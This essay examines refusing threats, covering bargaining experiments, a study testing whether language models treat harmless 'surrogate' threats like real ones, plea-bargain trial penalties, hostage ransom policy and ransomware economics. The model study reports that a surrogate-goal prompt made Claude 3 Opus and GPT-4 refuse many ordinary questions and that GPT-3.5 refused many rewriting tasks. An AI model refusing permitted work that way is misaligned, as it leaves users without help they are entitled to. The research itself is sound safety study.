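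People who have already refused together may also be harder to divide. In an earlier set of sessions, the students first played the version with equal offers. Approaching the buyers one at a time after that helped the seller only if he kept the first offer secret. Boone and colleagues suggest that good results in the earlier rounds had raised the buyers' expectations.

All these groups had only two buyers, while the Baron has up to 1,000 targets. Landeo describes an experiment by Smith in which the number of buyers made no significant difference, but the seller succeeded less often when he needed a larger share of them to sign. This is encouraging for the Baron's targets, since he needs more than ten in eleven of them to pay if he punishes every refusal. In another experiment by Landeo and Spier, the seller also succeeded less often when the would-be competitor sent messages to the buyers.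 The competitor stood to gain from the buyers' refusal, as a blackmailer's future targets might.

### Language models and burning money

A surrogate goal works only if the target responds to a harmless threat as she would to a real one. Oesterheld and colleagues used 101 scenarios to test whether language models do this. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. The company's ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours about his business, and its surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of its own money.

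The simplest of the four methods was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples, so that it would answer surrogate and ordinary threats alike. The third divided the task into three steps. The model decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and answered the rewritten version in a fresh session. The fourth used the same steps, but with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

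The model makes its decision in a fresh session that presents only an ordinary threat, so it cannot refuse on the basis of information that the threat is harmless.

The researchers gave a model each scenario twenty times. They compared how often it gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one. Fine-tuning produced the closest match, the three-step method was nearly as close, and the simple prompt did much worse. Neither fine-tuning nor the three-step method detectably changed the responses to ordinary threats.

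To look for side effects, Oesterheld and colleagues used 1,216 other scenarios in which a model could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat. An agent that cared too much about its surrogate goal might campaign against an artist who burned banknotes as a protest. The three-step method changed the models' behaviour by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9 points. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5 points if the model reasoned step by step before answering, and by more than 10 if it didn't.

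The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on general tests of ability, mostly because it refused more of the questions. GPT-4's scores on those tests didn't fall, but it refused far more often when asked whether it agreed with various statements. The three-step method and fine-tuning had little or no effect on ability scores.

These results come from models released in 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. It refused to rewrite many of the threats, so the three-step method gave usable answers in just 55 of the 101 scenarios. The models' original behaviour also depended partly on the prompts. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones until the researchers told them not to.

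The study also had no threatener who could choose between the two threats, so it didn't test whether he would believe the surrogate goal was real. It didn't include other targets who might learn from a bonfire, either. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary threat may affect a third party whom a simple surrogate threat would not. Alice's family faced this difficulty when a threat to kill her put pressure on all of them.

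### Testing resisters and imitators

The stakes for the students in Copenhagen were small. They received 10 Danish kroner for every 500 points, so the 335 points that each buyer gained from competition were worth less than a euro. Landeo notes that raising the stakes has had mixed effects in economic experiments, but experimenters cannot threaten volunteers with ruin. The students also knew everyone's payoffs from the instructions, whereas the Countess has to guess how much publication would hurt the Baron.

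None of these experiments deliberately included targets who would refuse even when they expected to lose by refusing. Jung and colleagues created strong monopolists by giving them payoffs that always favoured fighting, but did nothing similar for the targets. The closest case was in early trials of the language-model study, where some models seemed inclined never to give in. The researchers changed the prompt to get more varied behaviour, since a model that refuses every threat already treats ordinary and surrogate threats alike.

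Without known resisters, payers have nobody to imitate, so these experiments can't show whether a blackmailer would spare people who appear to be resisters. An experimenter could test this by paying one target a bonus for refusing. Suppose there are 22 targets with the Countess's payoffs and the bonus is more than 90. The target who is offered it then refuses even if she is certain of punishment. A Baron who threatens everyone makes 210 − 100 = 110, while one who spares only her makes 210.

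The experimenter could then give her a badge and let the other 21 buy copies for a small fee. Sparing everyone with a badge would still save the Baron 100, but he would lose 10 for each payer who bought one. He should therefore ignore the badges if he expects more than ten payers to buy them.

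## What happens to those who refuse: prosecutors, kidnappers and ransomware

Outside the laboratory, some defendants insist on a trial, some governments won't pay ransom for their kidnapped citizens, and some companies won't pay hackers who have locked their files. What happens to those who refuse depends partly on whether the threatener can identify them before choosing targets.

### How many defendants plead guilty

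In fiscal year 2025, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025, American federal courts sentenced people in 66,662 cases involving felonies or the most serious class of misdemeanour. The defendant had pleaded guilty in 65,099 of them, or 97.7%, and gone to trial in the other 1,563, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime*. The Commission's *2025 Sourcebook of Federal Sentencing Statistics* bases these figures on documents the Commission received. They cover only people whom a court sentenced, so they leave out defendants whom juries acquitted or whose charges prosecutors dropped.

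Immigration cases made up more than a third of the total, and 99.7% of those defendants pleaded guilty. Without them, the overall share of guilty pleas falls to 96.4%. For murder it was only 74.8%, perhaps because a plea to murder still brings such a long sentence that the defendant has less to lose by going to trial. *No Justice, No Pleas* (Crespo, 2022) cites a 2012 Supreme Court figure that 94% of state convictions come from guilty pleas.

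A prosecutor can rarely tell beforehand which defendants will refuse a plea deal, so he makes an offer and learns from the answer, as the Baron does when he writes to a thousand people at once. Many defendants may plead guilty because the evidence against them is strong and the offer is good, so the high share of guilty pleas doesn't show that he punishes those who refuse.

### Does refusing a plea bring a longer sentence?

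Most researchers have tried to answer this by comparing people convicted at trial with similar people who pleaded guilty. *Plea-Trial Differences in Federal Punishment* (Johnson, 2019) reviewed their work and found that sentences after a trial were on average 20% to 60% longer. Estimates for the federal courts ranged from one-sixth to two-thirds longer.

The federal estimates vary so much partly because researchers disagree about what to count. A defendant who pleads guilty usually gets a reduction for "acceptance of responsibility", which a defendant who goes to trial almost never gets. Researchers who count this reduction as part of the trial penalty find a much larger penalty than those who treat it separately. A 2015 study by Kim, quoted in Simple Justice's *The Trial Tax* (2015), put the federal penalty at about 64%, whereas leading researchers had reported 3% to 15%.

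Charge bargaining also hides some of the penalty. Suppose two men commit the same robbery, and one pleads guilty to theft while the other is convicted of robbery at trial. A researcher who only compares people convicted of the same crime will miss the second man's extra years, which are what she wants to measure. One way around this is to ask court officials to sentence an imaginary defendant. In an experiment that Johnson describes, officials gave the same robber ten years after a trial and six after a plea.

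Abrams (2013), in *Putting the Trial Penalty on Trial*, argued that the comparison itself was wrong. A defendant deciding whether to accept an offer doesn't know whether a jury would convict her, so she should count the chance of going free. Abrams used 42,552 cases begun between 1997 and 2001 in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago.

| Cook County cases | After a plea | After a trial |
|---|---|---|
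| Average sentence, leaving out zeros | 2.44 years | 2.91 years |
| Average sentence, counting zeros | 2.36 years | 1.25 years |
| Found guilty | 100% | 46% |

If acquittals are counted as sentences of zero years, defendants who went to trial received sentences more than a year shorter, on average, than those who pleaded guilty. In Ellsberg's terms, a defendant who would get 2.36 years for certain by pleading guilty, and who expected 2.91 years if convicted at trial, should have pleaded guilty only if she thought the chance of conviction was at least about 81%.

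But the 46% figure comes from people who chose to go to trial, many of them probably because the case against them was weak. A defendant whose fingerprints were on the safe can't assume she would have had the same chance. Abrams tried to correct for this in two ways. He adjusted for the type of crime, the number of charges and the defendant's age, race and sex, which left the gap at 1.15 years. He also used the court's random assignment of cases to judges, since longer-serving judges saw more pleas. This gave a similar result, though he conceded that the method was weak here. Longer-serving judges may also sentence differently. Kim argued that Abrams's own data supported the opposite conclusion.

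Johnson accepts that acquittals should count when a defendant is deciding whether to risk a trial. He objects only to using them to deny that judges treat defendants convicted after refusing to plead guilty more harshly. A prosecutor may punish refusal severely when he wins but lose so often that refusing was still the better choice for the people who tried it.

The newest evidence casts doubt on most of the earlier comparisons. *A (Plea) Offer You Can Refuse* (Abrams, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses records of offers that defendants turned down. On average, the first offer a defendant rejected carried a longer sentence than the one they eventually got, even among defendants convicted at trial. Earlier researchers usually had to assume that defendants who refused had turned down the same kind of offer that others accepted. If those who refuse get worse offers, the estimated penalty for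 refusing can be too large, too small or even have the wrong sign.

This finding also suggests that defendants who turn down a first offer are often just haggling. Armstrong's defendant hears one offer, rejects it on principle and gets the maximum. But a prosecutor has no particular reason to make an example of a defendant who rejects eight years in the hope of being offered six.

Some groups clearly do worse than average. *Is There a (Pre)Trial Penalty?* (2025) compares defendants in American cities over two decades and finds the longest sentences among those jailed before trial and then convicted by a jury. By contrast, Hafetz and Allenbaugh (2025) argue in *Sentencing Stats Show That the Trial Penalty Is Substantially Overstated* that this is true of the vast majority of white-collar cases.

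Weak evidence suggests that refusals might help other defendants. *Trial penalties in federal sentencing* reports that the penalty is larger in districts where caseloads put more pressure on courts and smaller in districts where more defendants go to trial. Frequent refusals may have weakened the threat, but it is equally plausible that more defendants go to trial where the penalty is smaller.

### When defendants refuse together

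American courts could not hold enough trials if many more defendants refused to plead guilty. At a conference in 2019, Crespo heard the head prosecutor of a large Pacific Northwest city say that his office filed about 7,000 felony cases a year and could hold no more than the 400 to 500 trials it already held. If just one in fifteen of the other defendants had also demanded a trial, the office would have had to hold nearly twice as many trials.

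Susan Burton, an organiser who had been in prison herself, proposed using this weakness. She asked what would happen if thousands of defendants all refused to plead guilty. The lawyer Michelle Alexander discussed Burton's question in the *New York Times* in 2012. Alexander concluded that the system would crash, but she warned Burton that prosecutors would threaten severe sentences to break the strike.

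Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar thought such a strike would fail because a prosecutor can work down a list, getting defendants to plead guilty one at a time. Crespo thinks they overstate the problem. A defendant has to enter her plea in open court, so the others can find out if she pleads guilty, which Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar worried they might not. Many defendants also know one another already, rather than being strangers as the two assumed, because imprisonment is concentrated in particular neighbourhoods. And working down a list takes time. If several hundred people demand trials in the same week, the courts may be swamped before the prosecutor has got far, and the constitutional right to a speedy trial limits how long he can delay the remaining cases.

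Crespo mainly objects that their model leaves out organisers, who can raise money for a striker's family and make people feel that they owe one another something. That could matter a great deal, because people who care about one another's losses will refuse at much longer odds than selfish people.

His best example is the prosecution of people arrested in Washington on 20 January 2017, during protests against Donald Trump's inauguration. Prosecutors charged 230 of them, some with conspiracy, which could have meant years in prison. The city's courts had held 226 jury trials in the previous year. More than half of the defendants signed an agreement to stand together in demanding trials. Twenty people pleaded guilty, and the prosecutors won no convictions against anyone else.

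Refusing spared the refusers in this case, and the people who gave in did worse. The case also fits poorly with the theory of the priority list. These defendants made their promise after they had been charged, when each could already guess how she ranked. Nothing bound them to keep it, so by Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's reasoning it should have collapsed.

But the prosecutors had other problems besides the joint refusal. A judge found that they had withheld evidence that might have helped the defence, and they came under investigation themselves. The city later paid $1.6 million to settle lawsuits over the arrests. The cases might have collapsed even if the defendants had never signed anything, although if they had all pleaded guilty in the first month, they would not have benefited from the collapse.

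Crespo lists similar successes after the Seattle trade protests of 1999, the Republican convention of 2000 and the pipeline protests at Standing Rock. These defendants were all protesters who shared a cause, and many had been arrested in a crowd, where it is hard to prove who did what. Crespo admits that they differ from ordinary defendants. A thousand people accused of unrelated burglaries have less reason to trust one another, and the prosecutor may have better evidence against each.

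Strikes led by lawyers have a worse record. Albert Alschuler, a law professor, described a lawyer who demanded a jury trial for every other client on his list after a judge sentenced one client to ten years. Nothing in the story suggests he had asked them. Both Alschuler and Crespo condemn this.

The opposite danger is that lawyers will talk their clients out of a strike the clients want. Crespo, a former public defender, says that if one of the Washington protesters had been his client, he would have warned her not to trust the rest. That would have been sound advice for a single defendant, but if 230 lawyers had given it, the protesters might never have reached their agreement.

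### Countries that refuse to pay kidnappers

The American policy of making no concessions to terrorists who hold hostages began with President Nixon's answer at a press conference. In March 1973, members of the Palestinian group Black September seized diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. Nixon said of giving in to blackmail, "we cannot do so and we will not do so." The captors heard this on the news and killed two Americans and a Belgian hours later.

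In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, Jenkins (2018) looked for evidence that the policy has since protected anyone. Jenkins has studied hostage-taking for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, since the early 1970s and has helped negotiate ransoms. His figures come from a University of Maryland database of terrorist incidents.

| Country | Citizens kidnapped, 1970–2016 | Reputation |
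|---|---|---|
| United States | 356 | refuses |
| United Kingdom | 149 | refuses |
| France | 143 | pays |
| Germany | 108 | pays |

If kidnappers avoided the citizens of countries that refuse, one would expect the opposite order. But the figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they don't adjust for how many people from each country the kidnappers could reach. There may have been more Americans to kidnap. The database is also incomplete and has no American figures for 1993.

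Jenkins says the policy might fail to deter kidnappers because they may not know about it, may not believe it, or may not care. They had some reason not to believe it, since the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran in the 1980s to get hostages out of Lebanon, and other governments have often made concessions to free Americans. The policy has also never stopped families and companies from paying, and a gang that wants money doesn't care whether it comes from the government or the victim's employer.

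Some kidnappers want something other than money, such as publicity or a human shield against bombing, and they get it even when the government refuses all their demands. Lapan and Sandler's model includes the same exception.

Two other studies that Jenkins discusses support his conclusion about who gets kidnapped. Loertscher and Milton (2015), writing for the military academy at West Point, found little evidence that jihadist groups chose victims by nationality. Mellon, Bergen and Sterman (2017), at the think tank New America, examined the cases of 1,185 Western hostages taken between 2001 and 2016 and found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken.

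Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) reached a different conclusion. They used a statistical model to find the dates when the rate of kidnapping changed, and compared the United States and Britain with the European Union and with ten countries reputed to pay. They estimated that concessions between 2001 and 2013 led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. On their account, Americans and Britons were still kidnapped, but many more would have been if their governments had been willing to pay.

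### Can both findings be right?

The studies partly answer different questions. New America compared nationalities, while Brandt and his co-authors asked how past concessions affected later kidnappings. Both results could be true if kidnappers take whichever foreigner they come across.

Suppose a gang can't tell Westerners' nationalities apart, and one in four Westerners comes from a country that never pays. If each of the others brings in a ransom of 100, the average captive brings in 75. If every country paid, the average would be 100, and the gang would kidnap more often. The refusing country therefore makes everyone safer, but its own citizens are no safer than the rest, so counting victims by nationality would wrongly suggest that refusing had no effect.

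This can't be the whole explanation, because Brandt and his co-authors also found that kidnappings rose among citizens of the countries that paid. The median rate rose by 80% for the European Union after 2006 and by 72% for the ten paying countries after 2008. This suggests that kidnappers had learned to target those citizens, but Jenkins points out that al Qaeda's kidnappers were then active in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans or Britons. The move to that region could have raised the European figures even if nobody had paid.

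It is also hard to know who paid. Governments deny paying, and the parties sometimes disguise a deal as a rescue or an escape. Brandt and his co-authors count concessions to kidnappers in 10.7% of American cases between 2001 and 2013 and in 23.8% of cases from the ten paying countries. So the study compared countries that seldom gave in with countries that gave in about twice as often, and none of them always paid or always refused, as a Countess with a fixed policy would.

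The evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing prevents it. Brazil released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in 1969, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss. But kidnappings also continued in Uruguay, where the government refused to make concessions. In Argentina, the government refused but companies paid, so the guerrillas turned from officials to executives, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

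Jenkins thinks what happens to the kidnappers matters more than either policy. Families in the United States routinely pay ransoms to ordinary criminals, but such kidnappings are rare there because the police usually catch the kidnappers. In South America in the 1970s, kidnappings fell after governments destroyed the groups behind them, often with great brutality.

### What refusal costs a hostage

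Kidnappers who take people at random learn their captives' nationalities soon afterwards. In some countries, criminal gangs seize anyone they can and sell the captives to terrorists, who can find out a captive's nationality before buying. Both groups can therefore identify a captive whose ransom is likely to be refused. They usually do so too late to prevent her capture, but it can still affect what happens to her next.

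Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of those from other Western countries. New America found that these groups freed eight in ten hostages from the European Union, but only one in three Britons and one in four Americans. It also found that more French hostages died after France began moving towards refusal in 2010.

Part of the gap probably reflects a desire for revenge rather than ransom policy, because the United States was bombing or fighting many of these groups. The British figures suggest the same, since jihadists killed 32% of their British hostages while other kidnappers killed 6%. However, Loertscher and Milton note that jihadists regard France much as they regard the United States, but released far more of their French hostages.

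Whether refusing saves lives depends on how much of the gap in death rates is due to policy. By Brandt and his co-authors' highest estimate, for every 100 Americans kidnapped, 187 would have been kidnapped if the government had paid. At the actual death rate, 47 of the 100 die. If paying would have cut the death rate to the 12% of other Westerners, about 22 of the 187 would have died, so refusing led to 25 more deaths. If paying would have cut it only to 30%, because the captors hated Americans anyway, 56 would have died, so refusing saved nine lives. The two policies lead to the same number of deaths if paying would have cut the death rate to about 25%.

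This sum leaves out the people terrorists kill with weapons bought with ransom money. Jenkins suggests thinking of a ransom as the number of rifles it would buy. Preventing such deaths gives governments a reason to refuse even if refusing does not deter kidnappers, though it is little comfort to the hostage.

### Killing one hostage to frighten others

Jenkins thinks some captors have used hostages as communal blackmail would predict. He writes that terrorists who hold people of several nationalities may kill an American partly to put pressure on the other countries. The Islamic State ransomed some hostages and publicly executed others. Professional negotiators similarly fear that criminals with many captives may kill a few to make the other captives' families pay quickly.

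A known refuser is in more danger from a kidnapper than from the Baron. The Baron had some reason to spare her, because he would have lost a lot by punishing her. A captor loses very little by killing a prisoner who will never bring a ransom, so if he wants to make an example of someone, he'll choose her. Being known as a refuser ought to have kept her from being taken, but once she is captive, it makes her the hostage he loses least by killing.

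That doesn't prove that captors had this motive in any particular case. The same execution can satisfy a wish for revenge, attract recruits and frighten a government that is still negotiating. Jenkins lists all of these as reasons without trying to separate them. To isolate the pressure on other countries, someone would have to find out whether their negotiators raised their offers after an execution, but those negotiators seldom publish their records.

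### Victims of ransomware

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until she pays for the key. Many attackers now also copy the files and threaten to release them. They can research a company before setting their demand. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Ransomware Negotiation*, cite an analysis of the Conti gang, which based its demands on public information about its victims' finances. But an attacker who knows that a company can pay may not know whether it will. Fang, Xu and Zhao (2020), in *Should the Ransomware be Paid?*, assume that the attacker has to guess how much the files are worth to their owner.

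Unlike the Baron, the ransomware attacker doesn't need to commit himself to the punishment. In Zhang and colleagues' model, deleting a victim's files costs him almost nothing and restoring them costs slightly more, so he has no reason to do anything but delete them once the victim refuses. He does need a reputation for restoring files after payment. If he has none, the model predicts that the victim will refuse and the attacker will delete the files.

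Some ransomware attackers take the money and restore nothing. A victim who thinks that half of all attackers do this should pay only if the ransom is less than half of what the files are worth to her. One attacker who cheats can therefore make victims less willing to pay the others.

If punishing victims costs an attacker little, he can still profit when many of them refuse. Suppose an attack costs him $20,000 and a successful one brings in $400,000. He profits if more than one victim in twenty pays, whereas the Baron needed more than ten in eleven to pay. If the usual payment rises to $2 million, the threshold falls to one in a hundred.

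Surveys suggest that victims have paid much more often than that. Fang and colleagues cite a figure of 70% among American business leaders. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Sophos, which sells security products, in which about 56% of organisations whose data had been encrypted got it back by paying in 2024. Both figures are too old to represent 2025 or 2026, and they come from different groups, so they don't show that payment has fallen. Victims also have reasons to keep quiet about paying.

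Even an accurate payment rate wouldn't show how many victims were resisters. Suppose victims' files are worth anything from nothing to $1 million to them, with every value equally likely. An attacker who can name only one price earns the most by asking for $500,000. Half of his victims then refuse because their files are worth less than that. If a fifth of all victims would never pay, $500,000 is still his best price, but the payment rate drops to 40% and his average takings fall from $250,000 per victim to $200,000. He goes on attacking everybody, resisters included, unless an attack costs him more than $200,000.

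A company with good backups may also refuse because it has less to lose, which raises its cut-off. Backups help the company whether or not anyone knows about them in advance, so they are a more dependable protection than a reputation for stubbornness. They don't help against the release of stolen files, which is presumably why attackers began stealing files.

Some governments have tried to turn public bodies into resisters by law. North Carolina banned its state and local agencies from paying ransoms for encrypted data in 2021, and Florida passed a similar ban in 2022. A ban has a big advantage over a promise because it applies to victims whose status is harder to fake than any sign the Baron's resisters had. Anyone can look up whether a victim is a county government, and a private company that would pay can't easily pose as one.

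For the ban to deter an attacker, he still has to check who his victim is before he attacks. Fang and colleagues assume that he exploits weaknesses in software that many kinds of victims use, regardless of who they are. If so, he may learn that he has locked a county's files only when he writes the ransom note, too late for the ban to deter him. He also has to believe that public bodies will obey the ban. If an attack costs him $20,000 and the ransom is $400,000, he should leave them alone only if he thinks fewer than one in twenty would find some way around the law. If the attack is largely automated and costs him $1,000, the threshold is one in 400. Italy and Colombia both outlawed kidnapping ransoms for a time, and Jenkins saw little effect.

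One would test whether such a ban works by comparing attacks on the bodies it covers with attacks on similar bodies elsewhere, before and after it took effect. The source of the attack counts would matter, because gangs that publish stolen files mostly name victims who haven't paid. If public bodies obeyed the ban, more of them could appear on the gangs' lists even if the number of attacks stayed the same.
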